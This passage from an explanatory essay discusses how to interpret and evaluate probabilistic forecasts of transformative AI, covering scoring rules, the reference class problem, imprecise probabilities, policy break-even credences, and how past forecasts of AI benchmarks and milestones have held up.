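The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio, so comparing their scores gives the same result. A said that nothing happening by 2031 was as likely as not. If nothing has happened by then, the evidence against her will be weaker than the evidence that two heads in a row give for a two-headed coin, even though many people will say that events refuted her.

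A single outcome cannot show that 50% or 5% was the right probability for transformative AI, because the best score always goes to the most extreme forecast on the correct side. If transformative AI arrives, a forecaster who gave it 99% will outscore one who gave it 50%, and a forecaster who gave it 100% will outscore them both.

A single event is slightly better evidence about a forecaster who has given a whole timeline. The invented forecaster whose yearly figures appeared at the start gave 12% to 2028. A rival who spreads her probability evenly over the thirty years from 2027 to 2056 gives 3.3% to each, so an arrival in 2028 would favour the first forecaster by 3.6 to 1. Years without an arrival are much weaker evidence. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2030, the ratio is 1.4 to 1 in the rival's favour. It is 1.5 to 1 at the end of 2033 and 1.4 to 1 again at the end of 2040, because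 by then the rival has also given probability to many years that passed without an arrival.

### What the probability of a single event is

On the *frequency* view, a probability is the proportion of cases of a given kind in which something happens. Rain and coin tosses have probabilities in this sense. The arrival of transformative AI has a probability only as a member of some larger class of events, so "a 20% chance by 2036" seems to have no meaning by itself.

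On the *subjective* view, the 20% is someone's credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives Bruno de Finetti's way of measuring it, as the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. This puts some limits on what she can reasonably believe. Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 30% chance of arriving from 2031 through 2040, and a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. Someone can sell her the first two bets for 30 cents each and buy the third from her for 45 cents. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and she loses 15 cents. Changing her figures to 25%, 25% and 50% would also give her a better total Brier score in every possible case.

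A person whose credences avoid such traps is *coherent*. But coherence is a weak requirement, and a coherent person could have a credence of either 5% or 50% in AGI by 2030. The philosopher Frank Ramsey thought a good credence should also match a frequency. On his view, if someone tends to conclude that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, the best credence for her to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. This makes frequencies the standard for beliefs again, and brings back the question of which frequency to use. A particular yellow toadstool may also be small, old and growing under an oak, and the proportion of unwholesome toadstools may be different for each description.

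This is the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every interpretation of probability, not only the frequency view. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which objective facts should constrain the credence. For example, Davidson's semi-informative prior is explicitly a credence, but it still depends on the reference classes he chose for AGI.

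People who grade forecasters also have to decide which questions belong together whenever they test calibration. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't believe a forecaster's prediction that aliens will land within a year just because that person had a good record at predicting elections, since the questions are too different.

### Why a forecaster cannot certify herself

A forecaster's confidence in her own calibration is not evidence that she is calibrated. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each result before making her next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Each forecast is the average outcome she expects given everything she knows that day, so she expects her errors to average zero. This holds for any set of days chosen without looking at their outcomes, such as all the days on which she said 30% or all the days after rain.

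The result has an awkward consequence. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the real temperature is higher on 80 days out of 100. By her own probabilities, the chance of it being higher on at least 80 days is less than one in a billion. An observer would conclude that she guesses too low. But if she is coherent, she has to put the record down to luck, because her original probabilities already specified how she would respond to every possible record, and she would depart from them if she now corrected for the bias.

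Dawid thought this counted against coherence as a complete account of rational belief. He recommended that people trust their own probabilities only while they seem to work, as they would a medical diagnosis program, although he accepted that revising them in this way is incoherent. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that nobody could write down in advance how she would respond to every future discovery. He also pointed out that coherence requires little, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is coherent. Oakes (1985) showed that any given set of forecasting probabilities could turn out to be miscalibrated, for example if it rains 60% of the time when the forecast is 10%.

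Two coherent forecasters can give transformative AI a 5% and a 50% chance of arriving by a given date, and each can expect to be vindicated. Neither will get decisive feedback until it arrives or the date passes, so evidence about whether to trust them has to come from other sources.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI shouldn't guide policy. They start from a political principle, that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose number supports a costly restriction therefore has to be able to justify it to a sceptic. They see three ways to do so and think that all of them fail:

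- **Induction** needs past cases that resemble the new one. Insurers have plenty of similar drivers, and the choice among past datasets might change their estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, the proposed comparisons include the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution, which say nothing about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- **Deduction** needs a trustworthy model. For asteroids, scientists have one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has anything similar for technology and politics.
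- **Subjective judgement** needs a reason to trust the judge. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close enough to zero to be invisible on a chart. No track record can settle which group is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about extinction, and only some of it applies to dates. The problem with induction applies in a milder form, because Davidson's reference classes, though weak, at least concern people trying to invent or discover things. The problem with deduction applies almost in full, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite attempts to estimate the computation AGI needs from the human brain as an example of shaky assumptions. Astronomers can estimate both how often asteroids hit Earth and how large one would have to be to cause a catastrophe. AI forecasters can measure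 how fast computing power and capabilities are growing, but not the level at which AI would become transformative.

Groups disagree much less about dates than about the probability of extinction. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The corresponding groups on the LEAP panel were three years apart on when AGI will arrive. The calculation about tiny probabilities also matters less for dates, since most of the credences in a timeline are well above 1%, although it does apply to someone who gives AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving next year.

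Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones are "more achievable and meaningful", and that success at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. They object that the outcomes being forecast are either ambiguous or unimportant. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

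### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, argues that people can sensibly give a probability to an event that will never be repeated. People already accept sentences such as "humanity probably won't land on Mars before 2050", and a percentage distinguishes unlikely from very unlikely more clearly than words do. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan quite differently for each.

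Alexander argues that a probability is not meant to show how much a forecaster knows, in reply to critics who say that a number suggests more knowledge than the forecaster has. She should give heads a 50% chance whether she knows that a coin is fair or knows that it is biased but not towards which side. Anyone who wants to know what the 50% is based on can ask her.

He also points to the record of successful forecasters such as the team Samotsvety. Events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and a business that relied on the team's figures would do better than one that picked numbers at random. If a number behaves in every way like the chance of an event, he sees no reason to call it anything else. He grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about a Mars landing or a president's impeachment.

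Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Alexander less than their titles suggest. They say they largely agree with him that unique events can have probabilities in principle, but they object that these particular probabilities have too little evidence behind them to justify restrictive policies.

This objection doesn't refute Alexander's argument about language, even though people do interpret numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. That astonished experts, but if she had said "fairly unlikely" instead of giving a number, nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding.

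Alexander's argument from Samotsvety is weaker when applied to AGI. The 17% is credible because of the team's record on questions that resolved, but no question like AGI by 2050 has resolved yet. He also says that someone with no knowledge should answer 50%. This gives nonsense for dates, because that person would have to give 50% to AGI by 2036 and 50% to AGI by 2046, which leaves no chance that it arrives in between. Alexander thinks that nobody is really in this position, and he is right, but then the probability depends entirely on what the forecaster knows and how she weighs it.

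Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid a judgement by declining to use a number. If $1 billion of preparation would prevent $20 billion of losses should AGI arrive by 2032, it is worth paying for at any credence above 5%. A government that looks only at expected costs and refuses to pay is acting as if its credence were lower. One reader of their essay made the related point that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, they also can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Their best answer is the political principle they began with, that a government needs stronger reasons to forbid something than to prepare for it. A poorly supported 20% credence in AGI by 2032 might therefore justify paying for the preparation without justifying a ban.

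### Calibration borrowed from other questions

One partial remedy is to test forecasters on questions that resolve soon and assume that some of their skill carries over. A reader can put a number on that assumption. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record gives AGI by 2036 a 40% chance, and the reader would have said 15%. If the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the record is relevant to this question, and would otherwise keep her own estimate, her new credence is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 15%, or 22.5%.

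Luck also affects a forecasting record more than one would expect from the number of questions, because the answers can depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a forecaster can win a contest by gambling. Suppose every question depends on one election that could go either way. An honest forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty gets a perfect 0 half the time and the worst possible 1 otherwise. Her average score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but she has an even chance of finishing first. Questions about AI in a given year similarly depend on whether progress was fast, so someone who was right about twenty benchmarks in a year of rapid progress may have made only one correct guess, that progress would be rapid.

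Paleka and colleagues, who study AI systems as forecasters, write that forecasting platforms tend to ask questions that competitive forecasters find interesting. A forecaster who scores well on these questions may not do as well on other subjects.

Another method, *reciprocal scoring*, avoids waiting for the outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, on the theory that the best way to do so is to work out the true answer. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it did as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it helps where there is little evidence to find, because forecasters can then do best by staying close to the last published median. That worry applies to AGI dates too, since the medians of earlier surveys are well known.

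### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster can also admit that her evidence doesn't support any one number. The theory of *imprecise probabilities* represents her opinion as a set of probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion and updates it by Bayes' rule. Her credence is then the range from the lowest member's probability to the highest.

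The standard motivation for using ranges of probabilities is a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. Both choices make sense if the chance of red is exactly one third, the chance of blue is a range from zero to two thirds, and people prefer bets whose odds they know. A range thus records how much evidence is behind a number, which Alexander leaves to a follow-up question.

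Ranges have drawbacks, however. Suppose a forecaster's range for AGI by 2036 is 5% to 50%, and every member of her committee accepts a likelihood ratio of 3 for some new result. Her range becomes 14% to 75%. The odds at the top are still 19 times the odds at the bottom, and no likelihood ratio that all the members share can change that. Very strong evidence would still bring their percentages together (a ratio of 1,000 would put them all between 98% and 99.9%), but moderate evidence can move them further apart, as it does here.

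Learning something can even make one of her precise credences imprecise. Suppose that her range for whether a company has secretly reached AC is 10% to 60%. An insider tosses a fair coin out of sight and truthfully tells her that it "matches", meaning that either it landed heads and the company has reached AC, or it landed tails and the company hasn't. Before the report, her credence in heads was exactly 50%. Each committee member's credence in heads now equals that member's credence in AC, so her range for heads is 10% to 60%. If the insider had reported a mismatch, the range would be 40% to 90%. Philosophers call this *dilation*. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* examines whether a different updating rule or a restriction on the permitted ranges could prevent or reduce dilation.

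Ranges can also lead to poor choices. Suppose her range for AGI by 2040 is 20% to 70%, and someone offers her two bets. One pays $15 if AGI arrives by then and costs her $10 if it doesn't. The other pays $15 if it doesn't arrive and costs her $10 if it does. Each bet loses money on average at some probabilities in her range, so under a cautious rule she would refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Choosing the 20% and the 70% also takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a single number.

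### Decisions that hold across the range

Often nobody needs to narrow the range. A measure is worth its cost if the credence is above its break-even point, which is the cost divided by the loss it would prevent. With invented figures, in billions of dollars:

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented if AGI arrives by 2032 | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI companies | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
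| Expanding unemployment insurance early | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Halting most AI development | 300 | 500 | 60% |

If a government's credence in AGI by 2032 ranges from 5% to 50%, monitoring is worthwhile throughout that range and a halt is not worthwhile at any point in it. Better forecasting could therefore change only the decision about insurance. The credence has to be conditional on the government doing nothing, because a halt would make AGI by 2032 less likely.

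Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind, which suit a range of estimates, but they say a policy should also be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Taken literally, that condition rules out most insurance, since fire insurance is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. A government that applied only Narayanan and Kapoor's test could end up with sensible measures that are far too small if transformative AI arrives early.

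The method also moves some of the guesswork from the date to the losses in the third column, which are at least as uncertain. Doubling the loss that a halt would prevent lowers the halt's break-even point from 60% to 30%, which is inside the range.

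## Testing forecasters on questions that have already resolved

A government deciding whether its range should run from 5% to 50% will want to know whose forecasts about AI have been right so far. The best-known early forecasts were much too optimistic. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

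Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for "How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to" (2012). More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years away. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed, which is a good reason to distrust a single expert's date. But people often publish a date because they have something striking to say, so we can't tell from this collection how well a typical researcher forecasts. Tournaments and panels reduce this problem by asking every participant the same questions.

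### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and then discussed them in groups that mixed the two. They could revise their forecasts after each discussion, and most spent dozens of hours on the project.

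By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
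| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt had seen the same pattern in an experiment from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

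The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. The superforecasters came closer on both questions because they expected less change. They seem to expect less change than experts do in every field, which made their AI forecasts less accurate.

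Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute points out that the questions favoured simple rules, because many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, the results don't support departing from a trend in AI on the basis of one's own judgement.

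The institute also wanted to know whether accurate forecasters share a particular view of the long run. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that no link exists, since 38 questions give only a noisy measure of skill and few of them were about AI. The long-term estimates were also of catastrophes, and a forecaster could be wrong about those but right about when AGI will arrive.

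For questions about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In a forum post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. The superforecasters outscored the experts, but only because they were better at predicting fellow superforecasters. The superforecasters then did worse than the experts on all four AI results, so a high reciprocal score is a doubtful reason to trust someone's forecasts about AI.

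### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The LEAP panel has produced more recent forecasts to check. Benjamin Todd, who joined it in August 2025, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts on 24 October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supplies all the figures in this table except those for LiveCodeBench Pro, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*:

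| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
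| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

The most striking result is in mathematics, where AI nearly reached Todd's 2030 figure more than three years early, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Some of the other errors are smaller than they look. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about METR's time horizon. If Todd means those answers, many panelists predicted a level for December that a model had already reached, so they were wrong partly because they hadn't seen the latest result.

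Published figures for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, differ. Todd says AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The institute says GPT-5.2 scored 33% and that its question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, which makes 33% the safer figure. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference. According to a comment on the institute's post, the test had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set of that size, 53% would be eight problems and the median expert's 14% would be about two.

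Luck matters a lot with so few problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and developers release many models. According to the same comment, earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though each had solved only one. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but this result alone doesn't show by how much.

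Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers, made predictions about AI in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated scores on one programming benchmark by seven percentage points and underestimated scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20. Their forecasts were worse outside the benchmarks. They expected the three leading companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, about half the true figure, and overestimated the share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem by a factor of about three.

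These people had unusually short timelines. Half of them expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey doesn't show that people with short timelines forecast AI better. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than the rest, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because they think benchmark results are weak evidence of how close such machines are.

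Predictions that AI would soon replace people at work have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 bold public claims, of which five have been settled. The only one that came true was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. The four that failed include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The number of American radiologists grew instead. Five claims chosen for being bold and public are a poor sample, and the site uses AI models to check its verdicts. Still, they fit the last row of the table, because people can underestimate AI's progress on tests in the same year that they overestimate how soon it will replace workers.

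### Open problems in mathematics

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, and a foundation offers $1 million for each. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Todd writes that nobody has formally validated the result yet and that doing so could take several years. By October, OpenAI was claiming solutions to hundreds of other open problems.

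On 26 November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Riemann Hypothesis. He says the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A proof that passes such a check is very unlikely to contain a false step, but mathematicians still have to confirm that it proves the right statement. Zvi's report is second-hand. The proof might not count towards a forecast about AI solving a problem unaided, because a mathematician helped to find it.

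If either claim holds, the median researcher was wrong by 28 years. Better-informed forecasters were surprised too. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. On the LEAP panel, according to Wladawsky-Berger, even the most sceptical quarter of experts gave a 30% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, so the surprise for them is mainly how soon it happened.

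The 28 years don't carry over to AGI forecasts. The same survey's date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2042, twelve years before its date for a solution to such a problem. That order made sense, since people had failed at these problems for decades. But a forecaster who believed in it and now accepts one of the proofs has to conclude either that AGI is already here or that the order was wrong, and almost everyone should conclude the latter. The proofs would then show both that progress has been fast and that famous mathematics problems are easier for AI, compared with the rest of human work, than researchers thought.

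### How the AI 2027 scenario has held up

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions, which two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reached $500 billion that June, but OpenAI didn't reach it until October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so by this rough measure the pace was a third of what they had predicted.

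Other predictions did better. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on a programming benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The grade for the time horizon prediction depends heavily on which trajectory the grader uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the trajectory the group says its model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the one it had published, which contained an error.

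Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They reached this figure by averaging over categories of prediction, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. That would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or between spring 2027 and spring 2028 at 90%. The choice between these grades moves the start by about nine months and the end by more than a year.

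Authors who grade themselves can choose which predictions to count and how to average them. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gives lower grades than averaging the individual predictions, although their 65% is near the top of the category range. They also published every numerical prediction with its result, so others can check the work. Their grade for uplift is the hardest to check. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a newsletter, one of the scenario's authors called it "more of an educated guess". He said the low grade came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025, when the scenario began. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded uplift as behind schedule. In November, using METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of schedule. The two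 measures differ somewhat, but such a large reversal in nine months suggests that neither grade deserves much weight.

The grades also cover only the part of the scenario that has already happened. Revenue and benchmark scores could match the scenario exactly through 2026, and coding could still not be fully automated in 2027. A good grade so far is therefore stronger evidence about the authors' estimate of speed than about their threshold.

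### How much a run of misses proves

Suppose AI beats a forecaster's median prediction on all twenty benchmarks she was asked about. If she was calibrated and the benchmarks were independent, the chance of this was about one in a million. But benchmark scores tend to rise together. If her errors follow a bell curve, the chance is about 5% when the correlation between them is 0.5, and about 18% when it is 0.8.

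Suppose a forecaster who always expects too little progress would see such a result half the time. If the benchmarks were independent, the evidence that she has this bias would be about 500,000 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, it would be about 10 to 1, and with 0.8, less than 3 to 1. The same caution applies to the comparison between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Multiplying the four ratios in that table gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If all four results reflect the fact that language models improved faster than expected, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

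Astral Codex Ten describes two explanations that forecasting researchers give for the misses. Some see one big correlated failure, in which people underestimated AI from 2022 to 2026, as even good forecasters sometimes will. On this view, progress may now slow to the pace they expected. Others think the usual winning strategy fails in AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, but in AI the people who trusted a big idea, such as scaling laws, did better.

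More benchmarks from the same years can't easily settle this, because the same surprise affected them all. Results from separate periods are more useful. Steinhardt's experiment, the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel cover partly different years, and forecasters were too slow in all three. If the three periods had been independent, an unbiased group would still have had a one-in-eight chance of being too slow in all of them. That is evidence of a real bias, but not overwhelming evidence. Respondents to the survey for 2025 were nearly right about most benchmarks, which suggests that any bias is limited to certain groups of forecasters and can be avoided.

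### From next year's benchmarks to a distant threshold

Forecasters are generally good at estimating probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as predicted, but forecasts were consistently too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. A group can therefore be calibrated overall and still consistently err in one direction on AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, likewise warns that superforecasting skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

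The evidence for that skill also comes mostly from short periods. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. That lead is impressive, but 300 days is less than a tenth of the time until 2036.

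There is little direct evidence about longer periods. In "Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics", Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The result is encouraging because some people evidently knew something useful about events decades away. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, unlike AI. The study also gives no rule for telling in advance whether expertise will help in forecasting AI, as it did with nuclear weapons but not with borders.

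A forecaster's record on benchmarks could still be some evidence about her timeline, because both depend partly on her beliefs about the speed of progress. But her timeline also depends on how capable she thinks AI must be to become transformative, and results so far may even be a reason to raise that threshold. Most forecasters expected modest progress and little effect on GDP or employment, and the effect has been small even though progress was faster than they expected.

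Suppose a forecaster thought transformative AI was 10 units of progress away and expected AI to advance 2 units a year. Two years later, AI has advanced 6 units instead of 4. At the new speed of 3 units a year, the remaining 4 units would take 16 months. But she had assumed that 6 units would have visible effects on the economy, and they didn't. If she therefore raises the total to 13 units, 7 remain, which would take 28 months. Her original forecast had three years left at this point, so the faster progress cuts the wait by 20 months and the higher total adds 12 back.

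There are two good reasons not to raise the threshold that much. Adoption takes time, so economic effects would lag behind capability even if AI were already powerful enough to produce them. Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected, which suggests that customers find the newer models more useful, not just better at tests.

### A fair correction to a timeline

A forecaster who has been too slow about benchmarks should probably expect the milestone somewhat earlier than she did. How much earlier depends on how much of her error she expects to persist and how much of the remaining wait it affects. Suppose that at the end of 2026 her median is eight years away, and that in the past AI improved 1.5 times as fast as she predicted:

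| How she reads her record | Median wait |
|---|---|
| The misses were bad luck and will not recur | 8 years |
| AI will keep improving 1.5 times as fast as she assumed | 5.3 years |
| Half of the extra speed will last | 6.4 years |
| Half will last, and it shortens only five of the eight years | 7 years |

In the last row, the other three years are for things that benchmarks don't measure, such as making AI reliable enough to work without supervision. Her record gives her no reason to change those three years. The fair correction in this example is about one year. Someone who treats every benchmark as separate proof of bias and applies the whole error to the whole wait would change the forecast by 2.7 years.

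The correction should also make early dates more likely, since forecasters in the 2022 tournament often gave less than a 10% chance to results that then occurred. Suppose she gave the milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2029 and 35% by the end of 2032. If she now thinks there is a 30% chance that everything happens twice as fast, her chance by the end of 2029 becomes 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 35%, or 17.5%.

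She should make either correction only to a forecast that still rests on the old assumptions. A forecast rebuilt from the latest models and trend already accounts for the past misses, so shortening its timeline because earlier forecasts were too slow would count those misses twice. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.
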